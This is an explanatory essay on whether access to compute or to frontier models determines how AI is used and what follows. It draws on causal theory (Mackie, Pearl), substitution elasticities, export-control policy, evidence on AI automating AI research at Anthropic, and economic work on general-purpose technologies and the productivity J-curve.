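# Does access to compute or frontier models determine how they are used and what follows?

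## What it means for an input to determine an outcome

Developers make modern AI models by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on specialised chips. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in arithmetic operations or chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to an AI system, and add the people whose expertise combines them. A finished model is itself an input when a hospital or law firm uses it alongside its own staff and records. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date.

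Governments already make policy based on beliefs about what access to compute leads to. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have also funded public computing facilities, partly so that academics can run experiments that only companies could otherwise afford. Banning chip sales makes sense if some outcome can't happen without the chips, while funding public facilities makes sense if access to compute produces an outcome. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

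### Forms of access

Access means being able to use an input, and the form of access affects what users can do and who can stop them. A company that owns its chips decides what to run on them. Meta, Google and Amazon are large enough to own their chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, but most developers rent from cloud providers, and three of these (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the market outside China. A developer can train its own model on a rented cluster, but the provider can end the rental.

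Most people who use AI have no chips or cluster of their own. They send requests over a network to a supplier's machines, which run the model and return answers. The supplier keeps the model, and can log requests, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. Holding the model's weights, the numbers set during training, is a much stronger form of access. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

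Chips are physical goods that only one party can hold at a time, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating compute on this difference. A government can stop a shipment of chips at a port, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy still needs compute to run it, and a great deal to run it for many users. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI compute was going into running models by 2024.

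### Four links between access and outcome

Suppose a hospital buys access to a model that can read medical scans, hoping to shorten the time patients wait for treatment. Four things have to go right for waits to get shorter.

- **Access to capability.** The hospital must end up able to read scans by machine. That takes a model good enough for its scanners and patients, and someone who can connect it to the hospital's records.
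- **Capability to use.** The radiologists must actually use it. They may distrust it, or a regulator or the supplier's contract may forbid this use.
- **Use to immediate result.** Reports must come out sooner without more errors.
- **Result to wider outcome.** Faster reports must lead to earlier treatment, and they won't if the delay lies in a shortage of surgeons.

The links in the chain are the same for a developer with a rented cluster, where the capability is a trained model and the wider outcome might be market share or a military advantage. The word "determine" obscures the differences between these links. Someone who says that compute determines the future of AI may mean only that more compute yields a better model, which is a claim about access and capability. A critic who replies that firms with good models have seen little profit is making a claim about the wider outcome, so both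 can be right.

The chance of reaching the wider outcome also falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of four links held in 80% of cases, only about 41% of the cases with access would reach that outcome (0.8⁴). This is only an illustration, since the real links surely differ in strength and a failure at one may make failure at the next more likely. Still, it is a reason to identify which link each piece of evidence is about.

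### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is something without which a result does not occur. A sufficient condition is something that guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary to open the door without violence, but it may not be sufficient, since somebody may have bolted the door from inside.

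Training a frontier model seems to require large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues write that without it such models are "out of reach". They also write that compute alone does not determine AI capabilities, and their examples support this. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, had a new idea but roughly the same data and compute as had been available before. Some specialised systems also perform impressively in narrow fields with far less compute than a frontier model needs. AI can therefore do some dangerous or valuable things without compute on the largest scale.

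Logic textbooks usually read "if A, then B" as making B a necessary condition of A, which can obscure the difference between a reason why something happened and a reason for thinking that it happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two. If every seminar that a man called Lambert attends is good, his contributions may make the seminars good, or he may be skilled at picking good ones and sit there in silence. His attendance predicts quality equally well either way. The same difficulty arises with compute and success. Most major developers of large models either belong to a big cloud company or have a partnership with one, and a cloud company presumably prefers partners that it expects to do well. If the laboratories with the most chips also build the best models, part of the reason may be that cloud companies chose laboratories that were already likely to succeed.

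### Mackie's account of causes

Few causes in ordinary life are necessary or sufficient on their own. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler overhead. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, though other sets could also have caused it. He called such a cause an *inus* condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

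In symbols, the result occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its package, and Y is any other package that would have been enough. For a country that wants a frontier model, A might be a large stock of advanced chips, and X the engineers, data, methods and electricity needed alongside them.

Y is the important term for anyone who hopes to control A. Mackie points out that if A belongs to every sufficient package, A is a necessary condition. Whether it does depends on how the result is described. If the result is that a country *trains* a frontier model, every sufficient package seems to include a great deal of compute. If the result is that a country *has* a frontier model, Y is not empty, because the country could download published weights or steal unpublished ones. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether compute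 is necessary because they have different results in mind.

Mackie also noticed that a causal question is incomplete until one specifies the set of cases being compared, which he called the causal field. "What causes influenza?" may mean what separates people who catch it from people who do not, and then the virus is a large part of the answer. It may also mean why some people exposed to the virus fall ill and others don't. The virus can't explain that difference, because everyone in the comparison was exposed to it.

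Much of the dispute over AI inputs comes from people making different comparisons. If a researcher compares employees who all have the same model, the difference between those who gain and those who do not must come from something else, such as skill or the way their firm organises work. Access may still have mattered a great deal, but this comparison cannot show it. If the researcher instead compares a laboratory with a hundred thousand chips to an equally talented one with a hundred, a difference in their results would point to compute rather than talent. The two findings are compatible because each comparison holds a different factor constant.

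### Blocking and producing

By definition, a result cannot occur without an input that is necessary for it. Whoever holds that input can therefore block the result single-handedly by withholding it, but cannot produce the result just by supplying it, because X, the rest of the package, is still needed.

This asymmetry applies to many policies. An export control, if it works, can hold a rival back however talented the rival is. A subsidy that gives academics free computing time removes an obstacle, but the results depend on whether they have good questions and enough engineers. The same government may therefore have much more power to hold others back by restricting compute than to produce results by supplying it.

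A supplier of a necessary input can block an outcome only if customers can't get that input elsewhere. Everyone who trains a large model needs compute, but a developer whom one cloud company turns away can go to another, so that company blocks nothing unless the others also refuse. Suppliers have more power to block when there are few of them, which is why Sastry and colleagues stress that a small number of firms dominate several steps in making advanced chips. Once a holder has sold the chips or published the weights, it can no longer withhold them. A supplier that could refuse can also influence what a customer does without refusing, by attaching conditions to the supply.

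### How often access was needed, and how often it would be enough

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are all-or-nothing terms, but most evidence about AI comes as rates, such as the share of people who finished a task with a tool and the share who finished it without one. In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned both notions into probabilities, defined by what would have happened to the same person had things been different. He thought purely logical accounts such as Mackie's were too weak for this, because their formulas are the same for a stable mechanism and a passing coincidence.

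The *probability of necessity* is the chance that someone who had access and succeeded would have failed without access. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that someone who had no access and failed would have succeeded with access.

In an invented trial, 100 people get access to a model and 100 do not, and all attempt the same task. Thirty succeed with access and five without. About five of the thirty would presumably have succeeded anyway, so 25 owe their success to access, and the probability of necessity is 25/30, or 83%. Of the 95 people who failed without access, about 25 would have succeeded with it, so the probability of sufficiency is 25/95, or 26%. Access was necessary for most of the successes in the group that had it, but giving it to the people who failed without it would still leave roughly three in four of them failing. People can therefore use the same trial to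 stress the power of access or to question it, depending on which percentage they quote.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formulas. Write $p_1$ for the success rate with access and $p_0$ for the rate without it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The two fractions have the same numerator but different groups in the denominator, so one can rise while the other falls, as further invented cases show.

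| Success with access | Success without access | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 83% | 26% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% | 75% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

A routine office task might look like the middle row. Most people manage it unaided, so access was seldom needed, but it would help most of those who fail. Training a frontier model is closer to the bottom row, where the input is required but hardly anyone who has it succeeds. Pearl's example of this kind is oxygen in a fire. The fire could not have happened without oxygen, but nobody offers oxygen as the explanation, because rooms containing oxygen almost never burn.

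The formulas hold only under two assumptions. One is that people got access as if at random, so that those with it and those without it were alike beforehand. Suppose instead that the people with access were more able, and that 15% of them would have succeeded without it, compared with 5% of the others. Half of their 30% success rate would then have occurred anyway, and the probability of necessity falls from 83% to 50%. This is the usual concern with records from firms and countries, because they don't get chips or software at random.

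The other assumption is that no one who would have succeeded alone fails because of the tool. This may not hold, since a model can talk a competent person into a wrong answer. Tian and Pearl show that even without this assumption, the data confine both probabilities to a range. In the trial above, necessity lies between 83% and 100%, and sufficiency between 26% and 32%. Both would be at their upper ends if the tool caused all five people who could have succeeded alone to fail, so that all thirty successes came from people who would otherwise have failed. These ranges are narrow enough that necessity is still much higher than sufficiency. The assumption of random assignment is a greater concern.

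### How easily one input replaces another

The trial treats access as something one has or lacks, but chips come in quantities. For quantities, economists use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which cost-conscious producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces the standard formula to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. With compute $C$, skilled work $S$, equal weights and an elasticity of $\sigma$ (sigma), output $Q$ is

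$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,S^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to $2/(1/C + 1/S)$. The table keeps skilled work at 1 throughout. When compute is also 1, output is 1. Doubling compute raises output to $2/(0.5 + 1)$, or 1.33. As compute grows without limit, $1/C$ approaches 0 and output approaches 2. At an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling, and enough compute makes up for any shortage of skilled work.

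| Elasticity | Output with no compute | Compute doubled to 2 | Compute at 100 | Compute unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

The columns for no compute and unlimited compute link the formula to the earlier definitions. When the elasticity is below 1, compute is strictly necessary, but skilled work sets a limit on output that no amount of compute can exceed. Once compute is abundant, the supplier of skilled work, rather than of compute, can raise or hold down output. When the elasticity is above 1, enough compute can do nearly everything, but it is no longer necessary, since some output remains without it. Within this formula at least, chips can be both indispensable and able to replace everything else only if the elasticity is very close to 1. The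 choice of elasticity hardly matters for small changes in compute. Doubling compute gives 1.33 in one case and 1.46 in another, a difference that could easily be undetectable in noisy data.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how far the laboratories shifted towards more compute per employee. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes. Because a useful experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, they then repeated the estimate, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It fell to −0.10,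 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that research needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions.

These results differ sharply, and the data are too thin to choose between them, with only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. The authors had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They concede that this nearly amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate also has a problem, because if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result.

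Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61 for his main calculation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He takes the figure from an existing model of AI and economic growth, so it isn't a measurement of AI laboratories either. He divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. When the elasticity is below 1, the human tasks cap total output even if the compute for running AI researchers is unlimited. The cap depends heavily on how many tasks are left to people. At 0.61, it is about six times what the human researchers could do alone if AI can perform half the tasks, and more than 360 times if AI can perform nine-tenths, so the cap can be too high to matter for a long time.

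None of these numbers applies to the hospital, where the scarce complement may be surgeons. Each elasticity describes a specific pair of inputs in a specific kind of work, and it probably rises as people find new ways to replace the scarce input.

### Three views

One view is that whoever holds the compute determines the outcome, because money can buy talent and methods can be copied, while advanced chips are scarce and easy to withhold. Another is that users' skills, firms and institutions determine it, because access spreads quickly but people still differ widely in what they can do with it. A third is that the terms of access determine it, because most users reach a frontier model through a supplier that can monitor their use and refuse to serve them.

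## The case that whoever holds the compute decides the outcome

People who hold this view usually begin with who has built frontier models so far. Sastry and colleagues call computing hardware "the key factor" in who could build the leading language models. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had either a lot of compute or large grants from organisations that did. Over the 13 years to 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years over the same period, or less than a hundredfold in total, so most of the growth in compute came from spending more on larger clusters.

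Rich Sutton, a pioneer of AI, drew a similar lesson from the field's history in 2019. Researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, and simple methods that could use more compute kept overtaking those systems.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or talent

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few companies can make it.

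Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. A government that wants to restrict large training runs can therefore find out whom to inspect. Satellite photographs don't show what the chips are computing, so the government still needs the operator to report that.

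Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can cut others off from it, if necessary by unplugging it. Governments have much less power over ideas. In the 1970s the United States tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. A government can therefore set a numerical limit and check whether developers keep to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives the example of a rule that applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Single companies dominate some steps in chip production, so a government with authority over one of them can affect buyers in many countries.

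Several parties can control the same compute at once. A laboratory that rents a cluster depends on a cloud company, which depends on a chip maker, and governments can overrule all three. People with no chips also have some influence. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *Our latest work* in May 2026 that frontier laboratories did not yet use most AI compute. The view that whoever holds the compute decides the outcome is therefore more plausible if it refers to the compute a holder devotes to building AI, rather than to all the compute it holds.

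Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need more than compute controls, because compute alone does not determine AI capabilities. Controls on large clusters would miss small specialised systems, including military ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given capability every year. Heim and colleagues reply that a few developers will probably keep the most capable models for as long as extra compute continues to improve performance. If they are right, compute determines who gets a capability first but has less influence over who has it a few years later.

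### How a lead in compute could grow

A laboratory uses compute to train models, run experiments that improve its training methods, and serve customers. In principle, each use helps it do more of the others, so an early lead could compound.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and some of these let it train an equally good model with less compute. Estimates of these savings range from threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process.

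The laboratory with the most compute may also gain more from each idea. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

$$\text{capability} = \min(\text{algorithms}, \text{compute}) \times \text{compute}$$

If algorithms and compute are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling the quality of the algorithms alone leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to exploit them, while doubling both raises it to 400. A rival with the same improved algorithms but only 5 units of compute has a capability of 25. Under these assumptions, someone who stole or downloaded the leader's methods would gain little without the leader's chips.

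In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at frontier scale and 1.5-fold for small ones. But this difference may exist only because laboratories, whose compute grew every year, had little reason to search for methods that work well on small clusters. A laboratory short of chips might find some.

Customers' payments should complete the loop by funding more chips. Customers seem easy to find, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that suppliers charge for, was growing much faster than supply. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories still get most of the money they spend from investors. Investors presumably prefer laboratories with good models, so having compute can also help a laboratory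 raise money for more. But investors can back a newcomer that has no compute.

Even a working feedback loop does not necessarily widen a lead. If two laboratories both triple their compute every year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. The ratio increases only if being ahead makes the larger laboratory grow faster, which depends on how much a good model helps its developer build the next one.

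### When AI does the skilled work

In the earlier example, doubling compute raised output by only a third because the amount of skilled work stayed the same. The most important argument for the compute view is that AI will remove this limit. A model that can write code, design experiments and interpret the results can do skilled work, and anyone with more compute can run more copies of it.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes perhaps the boldest version of this case. They write that if AI systems become able to build their own successors, the pace of progress becomes "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how quickly the systems discover more efficient algorithms. They believe this is already partly true, because "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources".

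In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output was $2/(1/C + 1/S)$, where $C$ is compute and $S$ is skilled work. If a laboratory can produce skilled work by running AI, and divides its compute between $C$ and $S$ in fixed proportions, doubling its compute doubles $S$ as well as $C$. Output then rises from 1 to $2/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2$.

In a middle case, skilled work consists of two equally important kinds of task, AI can do only one of them, and the two combine according to the same formula. Doubling compute then raises output to 1.6, and no amount of compute can raise it above 4.

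| Who does the skilled work | Output at the start | Compute doubled | Compute multiplied by 100 | Compute unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| People and AI, half the tasks each | 1 | 1.6 | 3.88 | 4 |
| AI | 1 | 2 | 100 | no ceiling |

If AI does all the skilled work, compute is nearly sufficient as well as necessary, because whoever holds it can use it to produce the other things they need. If AI does only half, compute raises the ceiling, but human work still determines where it is. The full argument therefore requires AI to take over even the tasks that are hardest for it. A weaker version requires only that the human share be small, because the ceiling in Tadepalli's calculation rose steeply as that share shrank.

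*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. If AI were taking over the skilled work, laboratories would presumably spend more of their research budgets on compute and less on salaries.

### How much of the work AI does so far

Anthropic's figures, reported by Raj in *AI is now building AI*, show that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of cases, it did at least large pieces of the work, under closer direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Around 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

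These numbers come from the company itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress, because the remaining human tasks may be the ones that delay the rest.

Deciding what to try next may be such a task. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. AI seems much more able to correct a researcher's mistakes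 than to replace a researcher who is choosing well.

AI did better on a problem with a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

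In a different experiment, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether spending more on AI labour keeps producing gains, as it does in the bottom row of the table. It set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it is much closer to the middle row than to the bottom one.

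Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating even if compute and staff stop growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. Because new improvements get harder to find, research effort must also triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. With compute and staff fixed, the extra effort has to come from better AI, so a 7-point gain must at least triple research effort, which is roughly 15% more per point.

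Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a March 2026 survey, the company's research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, as Anthropic itself expects. But the gain per point is probably rising, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

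The threshold also affects who wins. Below it, the growth rate in this model falls as algorithms improve, so a follower with the same compute and staff would gradually gain on the leader. A laboratory with more compute would stay ahead, but its lead would level off. Above the threshold, the leader would keep pulling away, and an early advantage in compute could be decisive.

METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

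This is probably the best evidence yet that AI can supply the skilled work needed to make use of compute. The speed-up came mostly from models helping researchers, and those models run on compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The pace also doubled while staff and compute were presumably still growing, so the doubling doesn't show that progress would accelerate without that growth.

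Outsiders can't check the part of the review that matters most here, METR's analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The analysis would help show whether human work still limits progress. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

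Even well-informed people disagree about how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it observed, or roughly a fortyfold speed-up of its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that about fivefold would be enough.

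### Policies based on this view

If compute decides the outcome, the obvious way to hold back a rival is to deny it chips. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2025 for controls on semiconductor exports to China, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly rebuked him. The case for controls is stronger if AI can do skilled work, because a country without chips could neither train large models nor run them as researchers. This argument does not establish whether the existing controls have held China back.

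As a narrower control, Heim and colleagues suggest selling chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others. Buyers could use them for smaller jobs but not combine thousands for a frontier training run. No such chips existed when they wrote. The American government has meanwhile extended its restrictions from chips to finished models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

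Governments can also supply compute. Heim and colleagues describe subsidies for work on public health, clean energy or defences against the misuse of AI, and grants of compute to academics, start-ups and poorer countries. More ambitiously, a government or alliance could buy a large reserve of compute and adjust how much is available to the economy, and so the pace of AI progress. That would work only if compute determines how fast AI advances. Heim and colleagues also warn that concentrating so much compute in one place would tempt officials and companies to abuse their control.

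Other proposals are about individuals. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) says he regularly uses up the allowance on his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. The $100 plan offers five times as much, but he can't easily afford it. He expects that the intelligence a person can apply to a task will soon be their own plus however much AI they can pay for. Richer people would then have better help with managing their money or negotiating with the government.

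On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one remedy, "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a share of a future model's compute to use, sell or donate.

A share of this kind would give people much less control than owning chips, because somebody else would still run the data centre. People short of money would probably sell their shares, so for them the scheme would amount to a cash payment that varies with the price of compute. Those who kept their shares would benefit equally only if they had equally good uses for them.

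### Capability and outcome

One objection is that nearly all of this evidence is about building better models, while the outcomes people care about come later. Favaro and Clark largely accept this. They write that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which holds that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, the job would be only five times faster. Anthropic ran into this problem when people there could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

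Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could accelerate its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Improving algorithms takes a narrow set of abilities, mostly in tasks such as coding where a computer can check the answer. A laboratory's models might improve rapidly at these tasks but remain mediocre at messier work, with little effect on the economy.

The objection is strong against predictions that whoever has the most compute will soon transform medicine or the economy. It is weaker where people or countries compete, because a bottleneck that slows everyone equally doesn't help the side that is behind. Sometimes a bottleneck adds to the power of whoever has the better model. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than the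 people responsible for the software could fix them. An attacker with an equally capable model could exploit such vulnerabilities immediately, while defenders were still waiting for fixes.

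## The case that skills, firms and institutions decide the outcome

Two hospitals can start paying for the same model on the same day, and a year later one may have shorter waits while nobody at the other uses it. People who hold the second view expect most of the important differences in AI's effects to be like this. They argue that access to a useful technology usually spreads, but users still have to work out what to do with it, and some are much better placed to do so than others. Most of the theory behind this view is older than current AI models.

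### General-purpose technologies

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies, which are used in many industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions by their users. Steam engines and electricity are standard examples.

The returns come late because they depend on further invention. A language model doesn't shorten a legal case until somebody builds a research tool that lawyers trust and a law firm changes how it checks its lawyers' work. Better models make such tools more worthwhile to build, which in turn raises the return on training better models.

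Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that chip makers and the industries that use chips each get only part of the benefit of their own work. A chip maker can't charge for all the value that other industries get from a better chip. An industry that finds a new use for chips enlarges the market and so helps pay for the next generation, but other industries benefit from this without compensating it. Both sides therefore tend to invest too little and too late. A supplier with complete control over chips would still depend on thousands of other companies to invent uses for them.

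Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg built a growth model on this idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In the model, each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complements, the other inputs that make it valuable. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough complements exist, and then growth picks up. They thought the productivity record of electrification might support this pattern.

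### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make a useful technology look harmful when companies first adopt it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Productivity is roughly output divided by the labour and capital used to produce it. A company that adopts AI has to retrain staff and redesign its procedures. Statisticians count the wages and equipment this takes but mostly miss the know-how and routines it produces, so the company looks less productive than it is. When the new routines later raise output, the company's workers and machines seem more productive than they are, because the routines were never recorded as an input.

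Suppose a company normally turns inputs worth 100 into output worth 100. For three years it diverts a tenth of its inputs to reorganising, and the new routines then add 6 to its output each year.

| Period | Recorded inputs | Recorded output | Measured productivity | Productivity counting the new routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| While reorganising | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
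| Afterwards | 100 | 106 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the routines count as 10 of extra output while the company builds them and as 6 of extra input once it uses them. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, so its graph looks roughly like a letter J.

The same error affects growth rates across a whole economy. For a single kind of investment, the formula in the paper amounts to

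$$\text{true growth} - \text{measured growth} = h \times s \times (g_I - g_K)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment, $s$ is recorded investment as a share of output, and $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. Suppose companies spend 2% of output on computers, and three dollars on reorganisation for every dollar they spend on computers. If investment grows by 25% a year and the capital stock by 10%, statistics understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the capital stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.3 points. Once the two growth rates are equal, the error disappears, even though companies are still making hidden investments.

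Brynjolfsson and colleagues used companies' stock market values to estimate how large these assets are. If investors value a company at more than it would cost to replace its recorded assets, the excess may be the value of assets missing from its accounts. Among listed American companies, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

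In a revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Software contributed more to this understatement than hardware did, and the effects of AI were still small.

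This is decent evidence that companies spend heavily on complements that don't appear in their accounts. The method would be harder to apply to AI companies today. The model assumes competitive firms, but investors may value a company highly because it controls something scarce, such as a large stock of advanced chips. The method would then count the value of access as the value of good organisation.

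The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. Low productivity after a company buys AI may mean that the company is still building the complements, or that the AI isn't much use to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the promise of new technology may be unfounded. Only a later rise in productivity can show which explanation is right, and people have to decide whether to keep investing before then.

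### Ding's theory of national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the theory of general-purpose technologies to rivalry between countries. He argues that these technologies raise growth slowly and through many industries at once, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, which may not be the one that invented them. This differs from a common account in which a country becomes powerful by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

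Suppose one country has the best AI, which raises productivity by 50%, but only companies that produce 5% of its output use it. Another country has an older version that raises productivity by only 20%, but companies that produce 40% of its output use it. The first country gains 2.5% and the second gains 8%. To match the second, the first would need companies that produce 16% of its output to use its AI.

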